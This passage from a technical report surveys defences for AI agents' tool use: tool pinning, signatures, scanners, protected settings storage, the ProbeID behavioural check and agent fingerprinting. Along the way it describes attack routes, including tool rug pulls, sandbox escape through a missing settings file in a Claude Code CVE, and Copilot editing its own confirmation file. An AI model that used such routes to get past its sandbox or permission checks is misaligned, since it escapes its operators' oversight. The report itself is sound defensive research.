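Anderson's study describes a *reference monitor*, a part of the system that checks each attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what the user may do. It must resist tampering and run on every attempt. It must be small enough to test completely, because otherwise nobody can be sure that it works. A commercial operating system of the time failed all three requirements. Its hardware kept each program within its own memory, but that check was off while most of the operating system ran on a program's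 behalf. With its supporting software, the system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test fully, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

A permission check has to cover every access and resist tampering. Claude Code's deny rule on a file fails the first requirement because a script can still open the file. Copilot failed the second because it could edit the file that controlled its own confirmations. Most defences proposed for agents meet only one of these requirements, so an operator has to combine several.

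### Fingerprints and signatures

A harness that pins a tool definition stores a fingerprint of it. If the definition no longer matches, the harness withholds the tool until the user approves the new version. It can also fingerprint more than the definition. In SchemaCaps, which Ameur and colleagues describe, the stored approval includes fingerprints of the command that starts the server, the input schema and the harness's own labels for harmless arguments.

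A fingerprint reveals that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding digital signatures to MCP. The mail supplier would create a pair of keys, keep one private and publish the other. It would use the private key to sign the whole definition of `send_report`, including its description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The harness would check the signature with the public key and reject the definition if the check failed. It would then compare the definition with the one the user had approved:

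| What the harness finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A tool the user has never approved | Asks the user |
| The approved version with the same content | Continues |
| The approved version number with different content | Records possible tampering and asks the user |
| A newer version | Asks the user |
| An older version | Follows the operator's policy: allow, warn or block |

The last row matters because an older version can be less safe, as the older DBHub release was.

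A signature stops an outsider from passing off another tool as the supplier's or altering the definition on its way to the harness, but the supplier can still sign a harmful definition. A harness protects against a rug pull by storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and requiring new approval when the definition changes, which it can do without signatures.

Signing a definition also fails to detect changes to the program behind the tool, as ETDI's own example of a rug pull shows. A user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper, and the supplier later alters the program on its server so that the tool also uploads financial documents. The definition stays the same, so its signature and fingerprint still match. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the signed definition include a fingerprint of the server's interface specification, which lists the requests the server accepts and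 the answers it returns. But a program can start copying files without changing its interface, and the supplier writes the specification, so it may not be accurate.

Signatures also don't check individual calls. ETDI does this with a separate policy engine, which decides whether to allow each call based on the tool's identity, the action, the resource and the circumstances. A faulty harness or server could bypass this engine, so Bhatt and colleagues say that both would need certification. They published working code but did not measure how well the scheme protects users. Suppliers would have to manage keys, and until many do, a harness that hides unsigned tools would hide almost all tools.

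Later proposals aim to verify the program as well as the definition. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes giving each agent a certificate containing a fingerprint of its whole set of tools. The fingerprint covers the source code of open-source tools, but only the public name, version and interface of closed-source ones, so the mail supplier could still change its program unnoticed. Even with open-source tools, somebody has to check that a remote server runs the published code.

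### A scanner that stopped pinning

Operators can pin tools with a separate scanner, without waiting for suppliers or harness makers. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* announced one, mcp-scan, with built-in pinning against rug pulls. It finds the servers listed in an agent's configuration files, connects to them and searches their tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Its pinning compared only descriptions, so it would have missed the new `cc` field in `send_report`.

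Version 0.4.6 of mcp-scan removed even its detection of changed descriptions, so an operator who had installed it for that purpose could lose the protection in a routine update without noticing. Another scanner, aiguard, fingerprints a server's whole tool list, so it can also detect new tools and changed schemas.

A scan finds only what the server offers at that moment. The data team's Monday scan would miss a change the supplier makes to the tool on Wednesday, before Friday's report. Connecting to a local server also starts its program, so the scan may run the code that the operator wanted to check first. Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* describes the product's proxy mode, which monitors messages between the agent and its servers while the agent works and can restrict tool calls. This mode comes closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that the check run every time.

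### Storage that the agent cannot change

Fingerprints and rules need protection too, because an agent that can rewrite a stored fingerprint can approve its own changes. An operator can keep them out of the agent's reach in three main ways.

Organisation-managed settings keep the rules where only administrators should be able to change them. A *read-only mount* prevents any program inside the sandbox from changing a file or folder, and the operating system enforces this. An *external proxy* is a separate program, ideally on another machine, that passes calls between the harness and the tool servers and applies its own rules.

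Managed settings and read-only mounts resist tampering, but the harness still has to apply the rules to each call. A proxy can both resist tampering and apply the rules, but only for calls that pass through it. For example, the data team's proxy could reject any `send_report` call with an address other than the team's. This would stop a `cc` to a stranger even if nobody had noticed the wider schema. A shell command that contacts the internet directly bypasses the proxy, so the team would also have to block that route. The proxy also can't control what the supplier's server does with the report afterwards.

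*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends deciding whether to authorise each tool call when it is made, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness along these lines, in which the model proposes actions and the application containing the agent authorises them. They claim no formal guarantee of safety.

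Two flaws in Claude Code show how protected storage can fail. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* describes the first, which GitHub rated 7.7 out of 10 for severity. The sandbox left a project's settings folder writable and protected particular files inside it, but it did not protect the shared settings file if that file was missing when Claude Code started. Code inside the sandbox could then create the file and add hooks, which would run outside the sandbox after a restart.

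According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-25725*, version 2.1.2 protects the settings file even when it is absent at startup. A test in a project that already had the file would not have revealed the problem. Making the whole folder read-only, as Codex's standard profile does for its project configuration, removes the need to list files that may not exist yet.

The second flaw affected the organisation-managed tier, where operators are supposed to keep their most important rules. On Windows, Claude Code loaded these settings from a shared location where ordinary users could create folders and files. NVD's *CVE-2026-35603 Detail* attributes the flaw to a missing check on who owned the folder and who could write to it. An ordinary user could therefore supply settings for everyone on the machine. The attack required a shared computer and another user who started Claude Code afterwards. The flaw's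 severity rating was 5.4.

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), who found the flaw, report in *CVE-2026-35603* that Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.75 by moving the settings to a write-protected folder, and emailed affected customers before the change. Tools from three other vendors had the same weakness and no fix when the researchers published in June 2026. Administrators can protect such tools by creating the folders in advance and allowing only administrators to write to them.

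In both cases, the harness trusted a file because of its location without checking who could write there. A harness should check a file's owner and permissions before letting the file override the user's settings.

### Checking what a tool does

None of these methods reliably detects a change to a tool's program when its definition stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to detect such changes by comparing a tool's current answers with those it gave when the operator first admitted it.

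At admission, ProbeID sends the tool up to 512 test calls that fit its input schema and stores the answers. It leaves out details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers. Before the agent uses the tool later, ProbeID repeats some or all of the test calls. It measures how far each new answer differs from the stored one, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a complete difference. Let D be the average over m test calls. If there is only one candidate tool, ProbeID accepts it when

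D ≤ s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here s is how much the tool's answers varied at admission, and δ is the accepted chance of error, which the researchers set at 0.05. For a tool that always gives the same answers, s is 0, and the permitted difference is 0.06 with 512 test calls and 0.24 with 32. With a single test call the formula gives 1.36, more than the maximum possible difference, so ProbeID cannot reject anything. A tool that changes its answer to one input in twenty can also pass, even with 512 test calls. When the researchers tried this on 22 local tools, 14 passed.

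ProbeID can also choose among several tools with identical descriptions, and makes no choice if two are too close. In a test with eight impostors, it found the original in 95.6% of cases, while choosing by description found it about one time in nine, no better than guessing.

The researchers recorded 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks to see how often real tools change. Seven tools changed their answers by more than their normal variation, although every server kept the same version number. Three were weather tools with new data. Another, which recommended Amazon documentation, drifted gradually until all its answers differed. The other three changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation, because a library they depended on was not pinned to a specific version. None of this is evidence of malice, but it shows that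 a server's behaviour can change even when its version is pinned.

Chen and colleagues then tested ProbeID as a gate in front of an agent doing 16 benchmark tasks with tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced some of the tools with versions that had the same definitions but sometimes gave wrong answers. They later repeated the agent's calls on the original tools to find out which answers had been wrong.

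| Tools and gate | Calls compared | Wrong answers | Tasks affected | Calls refused | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools, no gate | 1,388 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Original tools, up to 512 tests per check | 1,347 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 | 135,111 |
| Altered tools, no gate | 1,476 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered tools, up to 512 tests per check | 1,159 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 126,428 |
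| Altered tools, exact match on up to 32 tests | 1,138 | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 | 8,412 |

The gate removed most of the wrong answers without blocking any original tool. The researchers repeated the first four conditions three times and got the same number of affected tasks each time. The exact-match version did about as well with far fewer test calls, but they ran it only once and chose its settings after seeing earlier results.

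All the remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never reached the altered behaviour. One worked on named data that an earlier call had to create, so both versions returned the same "does not exist" error. More test calls of the same kind would not have helped.

The benchmark recorded every task as a success in the first four conditions, so by that measure the gate caused no task failures. But the benchmark also counted tasks with wrong answers as successes, as well as a task in which the gate had refused all seven calls to the unit converter. An operator who only checks whether the agent finishes its work would miss the same problems.

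ProbeID would not help with `send_report`. Each test call runs the tool, so a full check could send hundreds of emails. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their method to read-only tools and to copies in a sandbox. The tool would also pass the check if it secretly sent a copy of the report, because its answer would stay the same. A supplier that learned to recognise the test calls could answer them honestly and behave differently the rest of the time.

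### When the agent itself changes

The data team approved an agent with a particular model, instructions and set of tools. If the team later switches models, the old permissions still apply, but to an agent that nobody has evaluated. Several proposals from 2026 therefore suspend or withdraw an authorisation when the agent changes.

A service accepts one of Zhou's certificates only while the fingerprint of the agent's current tools matches the one inside the certificate. If the agent gains a tool, the certificate stops working until a person or organisation authorises the new set. The fingerprint does not cover conversations or memories, so ordinary use does not invalidate the certificate. Checking a certificate takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. The whole system also keeps tamper-evident logs. In tests with groups of 5 to 20 agents, it detected all seven kinds of attack without a false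 alarm.

The certificate also names the agent's model, but this doesn't prove which model is running. Zhou proposes checking this with special hardware or by repeating earlier requests and comparing the answers. The second method works less well for models whose answers vary, and the amount of variation differed almost sixfold across the nine models in the study.

*Anumati* (2026) covers agents that call other organisations' services. Before calling a service, an agent records that it has understood the service's rules, along with a fingerprint of its model, tools, system prompt and other settings. If the fingerprint changes, the agent must re-evaluate the rules, since a different model may interpret them differently. Each service decides how strict to be. A financial service might require renewed consent after any change, while a low-risk service might require it only after a new version.

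*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that fingerprinting only an agent's tools misses important changes, while fingerprinting everything flags too many harmless ones. An agent can also become more dangerous without any change to its parts. For example, a coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it has the same model and tools, but its next mistake could affect customers.

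They propose that an authorisation fix two things in advance. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the authorisation survives. If any other kind occurs, the checker suspends the authorisation, even if the agent can do nothing new. The *effect ceiling*, B, is the set of everything the agent may ever do under this authorisation. The agent's permissions at time t are

Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

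where Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the set of permissions that the software proposes for the agent at that moment. These permissions can shrink freely and can grow again if specified evidence supports it, but only within B. An agent's record of good work may justify using more of B, but it cannot raise the ceiling, because the agent helps to produce that record.

Zhang and Zhang distinguish six kinds of change. The table applies them to the reporting agent.

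| Kind of change | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The team switches to another model | Evaluate the agent again |
| Capability | The mail server adds `search_mailbox` | Recalculate the permissions, and ask if the agent needs more |
| Delegation | The agent starts a new kind of sub-agent | Limit the sub-agent to its task |
| Phase | The agent moves from drafting to sending | Apply separate permissions for sending |
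| Trust | Text from a spreadsheet becomes a lasting instruction | Record its source and review it before important actions |
| Enforcement | Somebody switches off the sandbox | Stop until someone outside the agent approves the change |

The paper proves that the agent's actions stay within the ceilings its users have set if four assumptions hold. The checker must cover every protected action, the agent must be unable to alter the checker, sub-agents must stay within a ceiling that a user has set, and the checker must know the most that each call can do. The first two are Anderson's requirements. The last would fail if the mail supplier secretly copied reports, since the checker would treat the call as only an email to the team. The paper offers a way to reason about the problem, but no measurements yet of how the scheme works in practice.

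An authorisation can also lapse after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests agents whose permission to publish software is withdrawn after they have read the approval. If the agent is not told, even a careful model cannot know that it should stop. The paper's remedy is to check the approval again as part of the publishing operation, which closes the gap between time of check and time of use.

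### What each defence covers

The table shows whether each defence would block a change or alert someone to it. "Protected files" means that the agent cannot change any of the files containing registrations, permission rules and role definitions.

| Change | Pinning the tool list | ETDI | SchemaCaps | ProbeID | Protected files | Agent fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
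| New description | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Wider schema | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Changed behaviour, same definition | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Edited permission | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Edited role | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |

Protected files stop the agent from registering a new server, but a connected server can still add a tool. Whether an agent fingerprint detects a change depends on what the fingerprint includes. *Anumati*'s covers the system prompt, for example, and Zhou's covers a tool's code only if the source is available. Protection for permission files must also cover every way of changing them. The write-time check blocks changes made through the agent's own settings tool, and the validator blocks those that arrive with an answer to a permission prompt.

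Pinning the tool list and protecting the files would cover every row except changed behaviour, which has no complete defence. Operators can limit the damage from changed behaviour with a sandbox, network restrictions and narrow credentials, which work even if nobody notices the change. The data team could also give the supplier's server only summary figures, so that a secret copy would reveal less.

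### The cost of asking again

The strictest defences produce the most approval requests. A user with ten servers like those that Ameur and colleagues studied would have to re-approve existing tools about 24 times a month if whole definitions were pinned, compared with eight times under SchemaCaps. Fingerprinting the agent would add more requests whenever the operator changed the model or the instructions.

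A dishonest supplier could encourage users to approve prompts unread by releasing a series of trivial updates before the harmful one. Bhatt and colleagues cite research on Android permissions in which people made safer decisions when requests were clear and took little effort. A prompt reading "`send_report` can now copy the report to any address" would be much more useful than a notice that the definition had changed.

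*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring a full new authorisation only when a change affects the basis for the existing approval. A small edit to a configuration file could therefore require one even if a major change elsewhere did not. People would get fewer approval requests, but the software that classifies changes would become part of the security system. If it misclassified a change that needed approval, nobody would be asked about it.

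Companies could also have one administrator review each change for everyone, which would reduce the work and leave more time for each decision. That person would need to understand what the tool does for different teams, and a mistake would affect every team.

The data team's agent runs on Friday evening, when nobody is there to approve changes. If the supplier corrects a typo in a tool definition that afternoon, strict pinning stops the report until Monday. The team could have the harness compare the definitions on Friday morning and request approval for any changes then. The harness would still need to repeat the check before sending the report, so a late change would sometimes delay it.
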